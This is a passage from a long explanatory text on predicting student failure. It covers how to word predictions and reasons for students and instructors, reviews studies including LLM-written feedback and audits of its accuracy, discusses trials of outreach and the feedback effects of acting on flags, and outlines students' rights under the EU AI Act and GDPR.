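A useful note gives counts instead of attribution scores, puts the direction of each reason into words and leaves room for what the instructor already knows. For the example student, using the invented calibration results from earlier, it could read:

> At the end of week 5, the model gives this student a 45% chance of passing the course. Of 100 past students with a similar score, 46 passed, so this is close to a coin toss. A student with average activity in this class would get 73%. The score is lower mainly because this student has attempted 3 of the 10 quizzes so far, while the class average is 6. Slightly irregular study hours lower the score a little, and watching 80% of the videos raises it a little. The model uses only quizzes, study times and videos, so it doesn't account for paid work, illness, offline study or prior knowledge. The score doesn't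 show why the student missed the quizzes, or whether doing more of them would help. If you already know the reason, it is a better guide than this score. Otherwise, you could ask how the course is going and what got in the way of the quizzes. Two more quizzes open next week.

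## Giving explanations to learners

A student who reads "45% chance of passing" may take it as a final judgment, while an instructor can weigh it against everything else they know about the student. A college has to decide whether to show students the prediction at all and, if so, whether to give a percentage or a label, which reasons to include, how to word them and what next step to suggest.

### Whether to show the prediction

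Students react differently to their own predictions. In *Predictive Learning Analytics and the Creation of Emotionally Adaptive Learning Environments*, researchers at Ulster University showed 42 students their predicted scores and asked them to name their emotions aloud. Some were curious and motivated, some felt comforted but sceptical, some were confused and fearful, and some were uninterested and doubted that the prediction was accurate. The researchers tried to include students classed as at risk, but none responded, so the study provides little evidence of how students react to low predicted scores.

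Telling students that they are predicted to fail may harm them. EdSurge's *When Student Success Efforts Backfire* (2018) reported that automatic emails to at-risk students can unintentionally push them out of college, depending on how the college handles the emails. One example came from a co-founder of Civitas Learning, a company that makes student-success software. An anecdote can't establish how often this happens. That would take a trial that measures dropout.

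A college can avoid the risk by showing predictions only to teachers. *Predictive learning analytics*, an article from the Society for Learning Analytics Research, leaves it to the teacher to judge whether a prediction is valid and whether to contact the student. It adds that struggling students may not have the courage to get in touch, so the teacher should write first.

Complete secrecy also has drawbacks. Students who don't know they were flagged can't point out a mistake, and they may have a legal right to an explanation. A reasonable compromise is to tell students that a model flagged their record, and to give the prediction itself to those who ask.

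### A percentage or a label

A label doesn't show how close the prediction was to the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the example student at 45% gets the same red light as a student at 5%. A reassuring label can also mislead. In the earlier MOOC example, most of the students without a flag didn't finish.

A percentage is more informative if the model is calibrated, but it can look far more exact than it is. One explanation that participants saw in the *iLLuMinaTE* study gave a student's chance of passing as 74.54%. It helps to round the percentage or give a count instead. For example, "Of 100 past students with a similar score, 46 passed" shows that many students in this position do pass.

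The Open University of Catalonia tells students the minimum grade they need next. This is useful whatever students think of the prediction, and there is some evidence that they want this kind of information most.

### What students ask for

In *From students with love*, Jivet, Scheffel and colleagues (2020) asked 247 computer science students in the Netherlands to rate the relevance of 26 dashboard elements from 1 to 5. Half the students imagined that they wanted to master the topic, and half that they wanted to pass the course. The table gives average ratings for eight elements.

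| Dashboard element | Goal: master the topic | Goal: pass the course |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for passing | 4.46 | 4.59 |
| Overall grade | 4.38 | 4.52 |
| Areas in need of improvement | 4.14 | 4.05 |
| Comparison with own past performance | 4.05 | 3.81 |
| Which topics to cover next or redo | 3.96 | 3.98 |
| How the software calculates the information | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Predictions of own learning behaviour | 3.40 | 3.36 |
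| Comparison with other students | 3.17 | 2.89 |

These students cared more about what to do next than about how the software works. The low rating for predictions is weaker evidence, because the item was about learning behaviour, so a pass-fail prediction might score differently. The students also rated a list of features without seeing any data about themselves.

Comparison with other students came last in both groups, although Jivet and colleagues note that it is the most common point of reference in existing dashboards. They suggest that Dutch students may be less competitive than those in the countries where most of this research takes place. They also cite studies in which common dashboard designs caused distress and anxiety in both high and low achievers. But ratings of this element varied more than those of any other, so some students want it. A dashboard could leave the comparison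 off until a student turns it on.

Students' dislike of being compared with classmates creates a problem for SHAP. When the whole class is the background data, an accurate translation of "quizzes: −1.2" is "you do fewer quizzes than the others". A message to the student can leave out the comparison and give only the count, "you have attempted 3 of the 10 quizzes so far".

### Reasons, wording and next steps

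Students tend to plan around whatever their feedback mentions, which is a good argument for leaving out reasons they can't act on. In *Exploring Learners' Self-reflection and Intended Actions After Consulting Learning Analytics Dashboards*, Giorgashvili, Jivet and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned trainee teachers to see either personalised feedback on their study habits or the class averages. After each of three units, the students wrote down what they would change, and the 417 who did so every time produced 1,251 texts. Those with personalised feedback planned to work on different things from those shown class averages, and the content of the feedback influenced what they wrote.

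This influence can also work against the student. One hint in the study advised switching between resources more often to make connections, because the software measured how much students linked ideas by how often they switched pages. A student who follows the hint will score higher on this measure but may not link any more ideas.

Students seem to like polite wording and concrete suggestions, at least those who reply. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, used a model to predict which students would fail a programming course, then emailed them. The emails gave feedback on the students' online participation and followed a framework that emphasises politeness and actionable information. Within two weeks, more than 30% of these students had visited activities they hadn't used before, though some would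 have done so anyway. In a follow-up survey, 60% of respondents wanted such emails more often than twice a semester. But only 9.27% of the at-risk students answered, and students upset by the emails were probably less likely to respond.

When an explanation suggests a next step, staff also need to be ready to help with it. In *Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics*, Asatryan, Neugebauer and colleagues (2026) asked 553 students at a German university what they wanted and expected from learning analytics. The students' lowest expectation was that teaching staff would have to act if the data showed a student was at risk. Offering a named tutor and a specific time would be better than writing "Contact us for support", which won't persuade students who don't expect a reply.

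Asatryan and colleagues also identified a cautious group of students, whose desire for learning analytics averaged 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 5.3 for all students. Their desire for data protection was above average. Some of these students may want no messages at all, and a college can let them opt out.

### How iLLuMinaTE writes feedback

Writing a personal message to every flagged student takes time, so researchers have begun to hand the job to language models. *iLLuMinaTE* does this in four steps:

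1. A BiLSTM uses a student's first five weeks of activity to predict a pass or a fail.
2. LIME, CEM or MC-LIME scores the features behind the prediction.
3. A language model receives the scores, the student's feature values and the course syllabus, along with instructions drawn from a theory of explanation. It selects the reasons and writes a short report.
4. A second prompt turns the report into a message of up to 200 words, in the tone of a comforting professor. The message covers the goal, how the student is doing and two actions for particular weeks.

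The theories differ on what an explanation should include. Under one, it should give causes that are unusual, recent and within the student's control. Under another, it should show why this outcome happened rather than some other one. Under a third, it should leave out whatever the student already knows, so the language model has to guess what that is.

The final prompt also forbids any mention of the prediction. Such a rule is hard to enforce by prompt alone, as one published example contains the sentence "You're currently on track to pass the course".

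### What the participants preferred

The researchers recruited 114 students online and asked them to imagine taking three MOOCs. Each participant compared explanations four at a time, three from iLLuMinaTE and one baseline made directly from the output of LIME, CEM or MC-LIME. Participants preferred an iLLuMinaTE text 89.52% of the time.

Participants chose an iLLuMinaTE text 89.52% of the time. This overstates their preference considerably, because three of the four texts came from iLLuMinaTE and random choice would have given 75%. Participants did prefer iLLuMinaTE, since they picked the baseline about 10% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

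It is also unclear what they preferred about the generated texts. The baselines began with phrases such as "This student is predicted to pass" and listed features under names like "StdTimeBetweenSessions". The generated texts addressed the reader as "you", mentioned course topics and suggested what to do in the coming weeks. A person could write a template with all these qualities, but the study didn't include one. Ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, even though one "theory" was just an instruction to think step by step. The friendlier format may therefore explain most of the result.

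The participants had little chance to judge whether the explanations were right. The study materials described the model as "over 90% accurate", but its balanced accuracy was 90.8% on one course and 80.3% and 76.8% on the other two. The explanations were about six real students from past courses, so participants couldn't check them against their own behaviour.

The paper also reports that performance improved by 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. These figures come from a simulation in which no student did any extra work and nobody measured learning. Participants chose one of ten actions for the following week, such as attempting more problems. The researchers then raised the matching features in the six students' records and asked a second BiLSTM for new predictions. Because each action corresponded to a feature of the model, higher predictions are roughly what one would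 expect. MC-LIME's lead is also unsurprising, because it searches for the changes that flip a prediction.

### When fluent text gets the numbers wrong

Language models can write contradictory messages from the same scores. In one example from the *iLLuMinaTE* paper, three models wrote to the same student using the same theory. GPT-4o's message described the student's engagement in week 5 as "notably low", while Llama 3's message praised the student's "high engagement" that week.

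The prompt may partly explain this. It gave the number of sessions in week 5 as 0.09, on a scale where 1 is the highest value for any student in any week. The prompt template doesn't include a class average, so the language models had no information on whether 0.09 was low or high. The output of a third model, Gemma 2, still described it as significantly low "compared to the average".

The paper's automatic quality check wasn't designed to catch messages that get the direction wrong. GPT-4o graded the messages by answering questions such as whether the text described abnormal causes, recent events and controllable factors, and a message with this error can still do all of that. Llama 3's messages scored above 0.99 on average.

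Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, examined the accuracy of generated explanations much more closely. Their system doesn't predict course failure. It estimates how much taking advanced mathematics at school would raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. A statistical model makes the estimate and splits it into contributions, which a large language model then describes. The researchers trained a small language model on about 7,300 of these descriptions. Once trained, the small model receives only the student's characteristics and generates the estimate, the contributions and the text without the other two models.

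The table compares the two sets of contributions for one student.

| Term | Statistical model | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | +0.2289 | +0.2289 |
| Type of school | −0.0463 | −0.0463 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.0382 | +0.0383 |
| Student's educational expectations | +0.0306 | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics achievement | −0.0409 | not mentioned |
| Sex | not mentioned | +0.0147 |
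| Mathematics achievement combined with school climate | −0.0156 | +0.0731 |
| Remainder | +0.0201 | −0.0101 |
| Estimated effect | +0.2150 | +0.3292 |

The combined term has the wrong sign and is about 4.7 times too large. The small model's text presents it as the strongest reason for a high estimate, but it slightly lowered the estimate. Both columns still add up exactly, so someone who checked the text only against the small model's figures would find no error.

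This student was an unusually bad case. The small model's top reason matched the statistical model's for 81% of the 1,834 test students. But 98.8% of its texts passed the audit of their wording and arithmetic, so a text could pass even if its main reason was wrong.

In simulations, Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the estimates used for training. With perfect estimates, none of the characteristics cited in the small model's texts were irrelevant, compared with about 26% with realistic estimates. In both cases, 99.8% of the texts had consistent figures, and the researchers conclude that fluency is not evidence of correctness.

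A language model that is given the real scores, as in iLLuMinaTE, doesn't have to reproduce them from memory, but it can still make errors. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of credit-risk explanations in which language models flipped the signs of scores they had been given, despite carefully designed prompts.

### Checking a message before sending it

A college that uses generated messages can adapt Pan's audit as follows:

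1. Before generating any text, save a table of the facts. For each reason, record the student's count, the class average, the signed contribution and whether the student can still act on it.
2. List every claim in the generated text, including claims without numbers, such as "low", "improving" or "mainly".
3. Compare each claim with the saved table, never with figures the language model produced. Reject the text if a number, week or direction is wrong, or if a reason isn't in the table.
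4. Check the emphasis. If the text calls something the main reason for a low prediction, it must have the largest negative contribution.
5. Check that each suggested activity exists and is still open, and delete any promise about grades.
6. If a text fails, send a fixed template instead.
7. Test the check itself by planting errors in correct messages, such as changing "low" to "high", and counting how many it catches.

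Three plausible explanations would mislead the example student. "Relying on videos is holding you back" is wrong because videos pushed the prediction towards a pass (+0.2). "Your main problem is irregular study" overstates the role of regularity, which contributed −0.2, compared with −1.2 for quizzes. "Two more quizzes will get you a pass" is unsupported because nobody has measured the effect of doing more quizzes.

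Software can compare the numbers, but a person or another language model has to judge the direction of a claim in free prose, and that model can also make mistakes. For a model with three features, a template is safer and cheaper because staff can check a dozen prewritten sentences once instead of checking every message. The dashboard that Giorgashvili and colleagues tested used rules to choose hints for each student. Language models are more useful when a message has to combine many features with the week's course content.

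### Rewriting a message to the example student

A careless system might send this:

> **Warning: you are at risk of failing**
>
> Our AI predicts that you will fail this course. You are behind most of your classmates. The main factors in your risk are quizzes, irregular study and videos. If you raise your quiz completion to 35%, you will pass.

The message presents a nearly even chance as a certainty and opens with a comparison that many students dislike. It cites videos as a problem, although they raised the prediction. Meeting the 35% target would bring the model's prediction only to 50%, and the target refers to quizzes the student could have attempted by now.

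A better version, assuming that the final exam decides who passes, would be:

> **Quizzes for next week**
>
> Hello,
>
> You've watched 80% of the videos so far and attempted 3 of the 10 quizzes. Two more quizzes open on Monday. They're a good way to find out which topics you might want to go over again. To pass the course, you need 50% in the final exam.
>
> If something is making the quizzes difficult, such as work, illness or the material itself, reply to this email or call me on Tuesday between 4 and 6. If you already know the material or are studying offline, you may not need to change anything.
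>
> I'm writing because a computer model flagged your record. It uses only quizzes, study times and videos, and it is often wrong. I can show you its prediction if you'd like to see it.
>
> Your tutor

The email leaves out study hours because they made little difference to the prediction. If the student asks for the prediction, the tutor can give the 45% along with the count of past students who passed. The tutor also has to be available by phone on Tuesday, so a college should send no more of these emails each week than its tutors can handle.

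## Acting on predictions and measuring the effect

Suppose a college sends an email like the tutor's to every flagged student, and 65% of them pass, up from 60% the year before. The exam may have been easier, or the students better prepared. Even if the email did help, its effect could have come from any of four things:

- the prediction, if students who learn that they might fail work harder
- the explanation, if a list of missed quizzes helps them decide what to work on
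- the message, if a friendly note makes them feel that someone has noticed them
- the support, if some of them phoned the tutor on Tuesday.

To measure the effect of one part of an intervention, a trial has to compare groups that differ only in that part. Most of the trials so far tested the message or the support. None of the trials described here compared students who saw a prediction with reasons to students who saw the same prediction without reasons.

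Students also have to be assigned to the groups at random, because those who respond to outreach differ from those who ignore it. Eastern Washington University credits its outreach with keeping about 528 extra students over five years, worth $4.57 million in tuition. According to EWU's *Early Warning System (EWS)*, students who engaged with the outreach were about 13 percentage points more likely to stay enrolled than those who didn't. But a gap like this could appear even if the outreach had no effect.

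### Telling students the prediction

Hasan and Khan (2023), in *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning*, came close to testing the effect of a prediction alone. They trained models on the homework, quiz and exam scores of 537 earlier students in a computing course at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, then randomly split 65 new students into two groups. In weeks 6, 9 and 12, an app showed 32 of them a forecast of their final grade in one of four categories, from "good" to "at risk", without reasons or advice. It showed the other 33 a message that it was unable to make a prediction.

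Three of the 32 students with forecasts failed the course, compared with nine of the other 33. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 36. The reported p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double it to above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Part of the gap may also come from harm to the comparison group. A student who reads three times that the software can't predict their result may start to worry, and Hasan and Khan acknowledge that these messages could have affected behaviour.

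### Using an explanation to choose the advice

Hur, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to a trial of explanations in *Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students*. They built a 90-minute online statistics lesson with 12 topics, each with a reading and a short quiz. They trained a random forest on data from 58 earlier participants to predict the final test score from the pretest, the quiz scores and the time spent on each reading.

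The software suggested a topic to each of 73 new participants after 30, 40 and 50 minutes of study. For 36 of them, it chose the quiz or reading with the most negative SHAP value. For the other 37, it followed simple rules the researchers wrote, suggesting an unopened topic if there was one and otherwise the topic with the least reading time.

Scores rose by 10.9 points out of 100 in the SHAP group and by 18.0 in the rules group. The researchers conclude that both methods helped to a similar degree, since the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 points in favour of SHAP to 14.6 in favour of the rules, so SHAP is unlikely to have been better by any useful amount.

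Several things may explain this. The final test had one question per topic, so opening an unread topic was nearly always a good idea, and the rules recommended doing so. The model was weak, with a typical error of 15 points. Ten people in the SHAP group stopped studying after their first suggestion, compared with three in the rules group.

The topic with the most negative SHAP value also isn't always the one where ten more minutes of reading would help most. The researchers could have estimated the gain for each topic directly by adding reading time to each in turn and rerunning the model.

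The trial compared two ways of choosing advice. Both groups received a recommendation and neither saw the SHAP values, so the trial doesn't show whether reading an explanation helps anyone learn.

### Changing the message

A much larger experiment in 2023 took place in a 14-week MOOC in supply chain analytics. The course team randomly assigned its 8,745 learners to one of three groups: no dashboard, a dashboard with progress charts and general encouragement, or a dashboard with the same charts and advice matched to the learner's progress. The team chose measures that had predicted grades in earlier runs, such as practice problems submitted. But the dashboard didn't include a pass-fail prediction or an explanation of one, so the experiment tested the message.

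| | No dashboard | Dashboard | Dashboard with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 2,886 | 2,952 | 2,907 |
| Paid for the certificate track | 15.7% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Average hours in the course | 10.8 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Median hours in the course | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average final grade, paying learners only | 39% | 35% | 37% |

The advice led about 70 more people to pay, a statistically significant increase. The charts alone made no difference. More than half of each group spent under 30 minutes in the course, so a few very active learners account for the difference in average hours.

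Grades didn't differ significantly, but they are hard to interpret because only paying learners could take the exam, and the advice changed who paid. If the extra payers were less prepared, their low grades could hide an improvement among the others. Comparing the share of *all* assigned learners who earned a certificate would avoid this problem.

Warning emails have had mixed effects. Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on Students*, evaluated emails that a German university sent to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. The emails had no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning, especially outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students didn't respond. In programmes with a fixed structure, the probability of dropping out rose slightly.

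Taking fewer exams can be a sensible response to a heavy workload, but it can also delay a degree. In a structured programme, postponing one exam may block the courses that build on it, which might explain the rise in dropout. These results are for subgroups, though, so they are more likely to be due to chance than an overall effect would be.

*FragSte 2.0* describes a German project that also emailed students based on dropout predictions, but struggled to recruit students for its online self-assessment. Very few took part, even for a small payment, and participation rose only when the researchers approached students in their classes.

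Three English trials also found no measurable effect on engagement, according to *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) from TASO, a charity that evaluates student support in higher education. At the University of Staffordshire, half of the 2,277 first-year students in the trial were due to get an app notification if they attended less than 60% of their classes during a two-week check, and the other half got none. Across both groups, 660 students fell below 60% at least once. The notifications had no significant effect on attendance or logins. At Northumbria University, emails made no difference to how many students asked for support or withdrew.

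The third trial, at the University of East Anglia, compared a 100-word email with the usual 700-word one. More students clicked a link to confirm they had read the short email (28% against 8%), but attendance was no better. All three universities directed students to wellbeing services, which may not help much if a student is stuck on the quizzes.

### Adding a phone call

TASO had already commissioned two trials of student support in 2022. In TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), the university used a fixed rule rather than a trained model to flag students who had used none of its systems for 10 days, or 14 days for students past their first year. Of the 2,207 flagged students, 1,045 were due to get a phone call without having to request it, and the other 1,162 got an email inviting them to request one.

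Calling students automatically reached far more of them than having them book a call. In the first group, 41% answered, while only 50 students in the second group booked a call and about 3% of that group spoke to someone. Yet both groups averaged about 1.8 on a five-point engagement scale over the next ten days. The estimated effect of automatic calls was 0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.08), so a large short-term effect is unlikely.

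TASO's *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) covers 514 flagged students. All got an email about available support, and half were also due to get a text message and a call. By week 9, 58% of the engagement ratings in both groups were red, the lowest level. The estimated effect was 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 5. The university made its second round of calls during week 9, too late to change these results much, but there was no significant difference in week 12 either.

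Neither trial had a group without any contact, so they can't show whether the emails helped. TASO recommends testing that next. It also reports that students liked the calls, and that some felt "the university cared". But one phone call is little support, so we can infer little from these results about weekly tutoring. Neither trial measured whether students passed their courses.

### What happened in Wisconsin's schools

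The longest record of acting on predictions comes from schools rather than online courses. Every year since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted how likely public-school students in grades 5 to 8 are to finish high school on time. Schools see a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 students.

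The labels sorted students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

To estimate whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who had almost the same score but different labels. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the effect could be substantial or zero. The comparison measures the combined effect of the prediction and whatever each school did about it, and only for students near the cut-off.

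Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores at all. Once a model includes facts about the school and district, adding a student's own test scores and absences improves its predictions only slightly. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that directing help to students in the highest-risk schools would raise graduation by as much as the individual scores do.

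Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring only helps students who are behind in mathematics, a school still has to find out who they are. The argument also depends on the large differences between Wisconsin's school districts, while students in a single online course share the same environment. But a college with many courses could try something similar by giving extra tutors to the courses with the highest failure rates, then checking whether flagging individual students works better.

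### How acting on a flag changes the data

A model learns from the outcomes of past students. Once staff act on its predictions, later outcomes partly reflect the staff's actions, and the next model learns from those outcomes too.

Suppose students who attempt few quizzes have a 40% pass rate without help and a 60% pass rate with tutoring. In the first year, the model flags them all, the college tutors them, and 60% pass. A model retrained on that year's data predicts that such students will pass, so it doesn't flag them, the college doesn't tutor them, and the pass rate falls back to 40%. The explanations also change, because attempting few quizzes now appears to matter less.

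In Wisconsin this feedback takes years to arrive. Each year the state retrains its models on the five most recent groups whose graduation results it knows. It trained the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders on data from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, many of whom went through high school after the warnings had begun.

Messages can also change what a feature means. The *FragSte 2.0* project found that exam registrations predicted dropout about as well as exam results did. But some students in the Berens study responded to a warning by registering for fewer exams. A short exam list could then mean that a student is either planning carefully or giving up.

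Recording who received help doesn't fully solve the problem. Colleges give tutoring to the students who seem most likely to fail, so a model with "received tutoring" as a feature may learn that tutoring predicts failure. An explanation could then list tutoring among the reasons the model predicts a student will fail.

A flag can also cause the failure it predicts. A student might read a warning and give up, or a tutor might advise a flagged student to withdraw. If the college counts withdrawals as failures, as Lê and colleagues did, a student who follows that advice confirms the prediction. The table shows 100 invented students, all flagged, half of whom would pass if nobody acted on the flags.

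| What the flag leads to | Students who pass | Flags that appear correct |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50% |
| Help that works | 65 | 35% |
| Discouragement | 40 | 60% |

A model's measured accuracy falls when its flags help students pass and rises when they cause students to fail. A college that judges a live system by its accuracy could therefore keep a harmful one and scrap a useful one. To measure accuracy without this interference, the college needs a random group of flagged students for whom nobody acts on the flag. It can also use their results to train the next model.

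### What false alarms and missed students cost

False alarms take up staff time and may discourage students who would have passed. Take another 100 flagged students, half of whom would pass anyway. A tutor spends half an hour on each, including attempts to reach them, for a total of 50 hours. If 41% answer, as at Nottingham Trent, the tutor speaks to about 20 of the 50 who would otherwise fail. If one in ten of those conversations leads to a pass, the college gains two passes at a cost of 25 hours each. But if the flag also leads one in 50 of the others to give up, the net gain is one. (The one in ten is a guess, and the English trials provide no evidence for it.)

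Missed students are harder to count because nobody contacts them. The University of East Anglia emailed students in week 7 if they had attended less than 60% of their classes in the first five weeks. A student who never attended got no email until week 7, and a student who attended 65% of classes did not get one. Staff wanted to include more students, but one pointed out that this would give advisers more work.

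The choice of warning system also affects which at-risk students a university misses. At Northumbria, 3,093 students counted as at risk because they had a low wellbeing score at enrolment or a low predicted chance of continuing, but only 261 met both criteria. The two measures capture different problems, so a university that relies on one may miss students the other would identify.

Some groups may also wait longer for help than others at equal risk. In Wisconsin, among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students scored closer to 0.6. Schools that start with the lowest-scoring students would reach the White students first.

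### The missing trial

A trial of explanations would randomly assign flagged students to four groups. For the example student, the messages would differ as follows:

| Group | Text that differs |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Prediction only | "Of 100 past students with a similar score, 46 passed." |
| Reasons only | "You have attempted 3 of the 10 quizzes so far." |
| Prediction and reasons | Both sentences, with the second introduced as the main reason for the score |

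The three messages would otherwise be identical, including the greeting, the offer of a call and the date for the next quizzes. Students in all four groups could still use the college's normal support, and tutors wouldn't know who was in which group.

The main comparison is between students who get both the prediction and the reasons and those who get only the prediction, because it isolates the effect of adding reasons. Comparing either group with the no-message group would also include the effect of hearing from the college at all. The reasons-only message can't describe missed quizzes as reasons for a low prediction without revealing the prediction, so it tests only the effect of reminding students of their own records.

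Suppose 60% of flagged students pass with the prediction alone, and the college wants to detect a rise to 65% when it adds reasons. The number of students needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these pass rates,

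n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470.

A trial with four groups needs about 5,880 flagged students. If the model flags a quarter of each class, that takes about 23,500 enrolments, so most colleges would have to pool many courses or work with other colleges. With three planned comparisons instead of one, a standard correction raises the requirement from about 1,470 to about 1,960 students per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 62%, would take about 9,300 per group. A trial with groups the size of Hasan and Khan's could reliably detect only a jump from 60% to about 89%.

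The earlier trials suggest several practical rules:

- Use passing the course as the main outcome. Count everyone in the group they were assigned to, and count students who withdraw as not passing. Engagement scores are a poor substitute because a student can raise them just by logging in to read the message.
- Assign each student to a group at the moment the software flags them. TASO recommends that developers build this into their systems. Nottingham Trent had to randomise 26,667 students in advance, and only 8% of them went on to trigger an alert.
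- Don't send the comparison group a false message, such as one saying that no prediction is possible.
- Test the explanations for faithfulness and stability first. If the top reason changes from one run to the next, a result of "no effect" may only mean that the reasons were bad.
- Log what each student actually received, and save a copy of the data as the trial runs. An error on a single day at Nottingham Trent gave 170 students the wrong treatment, and TASO warns that analytics systems can change old records. Ho et al. (2026) devote part of their review of an unsuccessful trial with at-risk commerce students to unusable data.
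- Ask someone outside the team to check partway through whether more students are withdrawing after one of the messages, and to stop the trial if so.

Evidence that messages help students pass is currently weak, and the German results suggest that a warning may sometimes do harm. This weakens the objection some people will have to leaving a quarter of flagged students without a message.

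## What students are entitled to know and contest

In Europe, a student's rights depend mostly on what the college does with a prediction. If the college only uses it to send a friendly email, the student can see the data behind it, correct mistakes and perhaps object to the profiling. If the college uses the same prediction to stop the student from enrolling, the student can also demand an explanation and challenge the decision. The relevant EU laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to personal data since 2018, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk and is still being phased in.

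### Whether a failure warning is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk. In education, these are systems intended to:

- decide who gets into an institution, or assign people to one
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer someone's learning
- assess what level of education a person should receive or can access
- detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

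The list doesn't mention failure warnings. The second item comes closest, and its phrase about steering could cover a warning that sends students to remedial exercises. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this item only to evaluations that feed into a final grade or qualification, and exclude platforms that track students' engagement and give teachers insights. A course-level warning used only to offer support is therefore probably not high-risk.

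That could still change. The guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The draft is also a little inconsistent, since it lists recommending remedial modules as one use of an evaluation of learning outcomes.

A warning system can become high-risk if staff use its output for something other than support. In one of the European Commission's examples, a learning assistant is high-risk because teachers use its progress reports when deciding grades. Systems that assign students to courses or assess eligibility for scholarships are also high-risk. All of these systems are high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but it never exempts those that profile people, and predicting a named student's result is profiling.

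Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, so a vendor can sell a dashboard for tutoring without meeting the high-risk duties. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Article 25 covers repurposing, so a college that then uses the dashboard to block enrolment may itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

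### What Article 86 gives students, and when

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, sets these conditions:

1. An organisation made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. (Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.)
2. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
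3. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation then has to explain clearly what role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the right's practical effect may be limited for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

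The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines. As of December 2026, colleges don't have to meet these duties.

The amended timetable, reproduced in *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu, doesn't postpone the separate chapter that contains Article 86, so students have formally had this right since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and a college could argue that it owes no explanation before then. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a student's request.

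Systems already in use in December 2027 may not have to follow the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year counts as a significant change.

### When a flag is an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't cover an automatic email suggesting two quizzes, because the effects are too small, or a committee's decision to expel a student after a full hearing, because that decision isn't automated.

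A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a member of staff is involved. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities also require the person reviewing a decision to have the authority and competence to change it.

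A tutor who looks at the student's record, considers what else they know and sometimes ignores the flag is making their own decision. A registrar who blocks everyone below 50% is only carrying out the software's decision. Between these extremes, the best evidence of who made the decision is how often staff depart from the flag and what they looked at before deciding. If a registrar approved each of last year's 500 flags within seconds, a court would be unlikely to conclude that a person had made those decisions.

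The GDPR allows a college to make automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A college would struggle to show that it can't teach a student without forecasting their result. Consent is also doubtful if a student who refuses could lose their place. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, which is another reason to keep these features out of the model.

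### What the Court decided in 2025

Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency had also told her that it gave certain personal details "equal weighting", which didn't explain the refusal.

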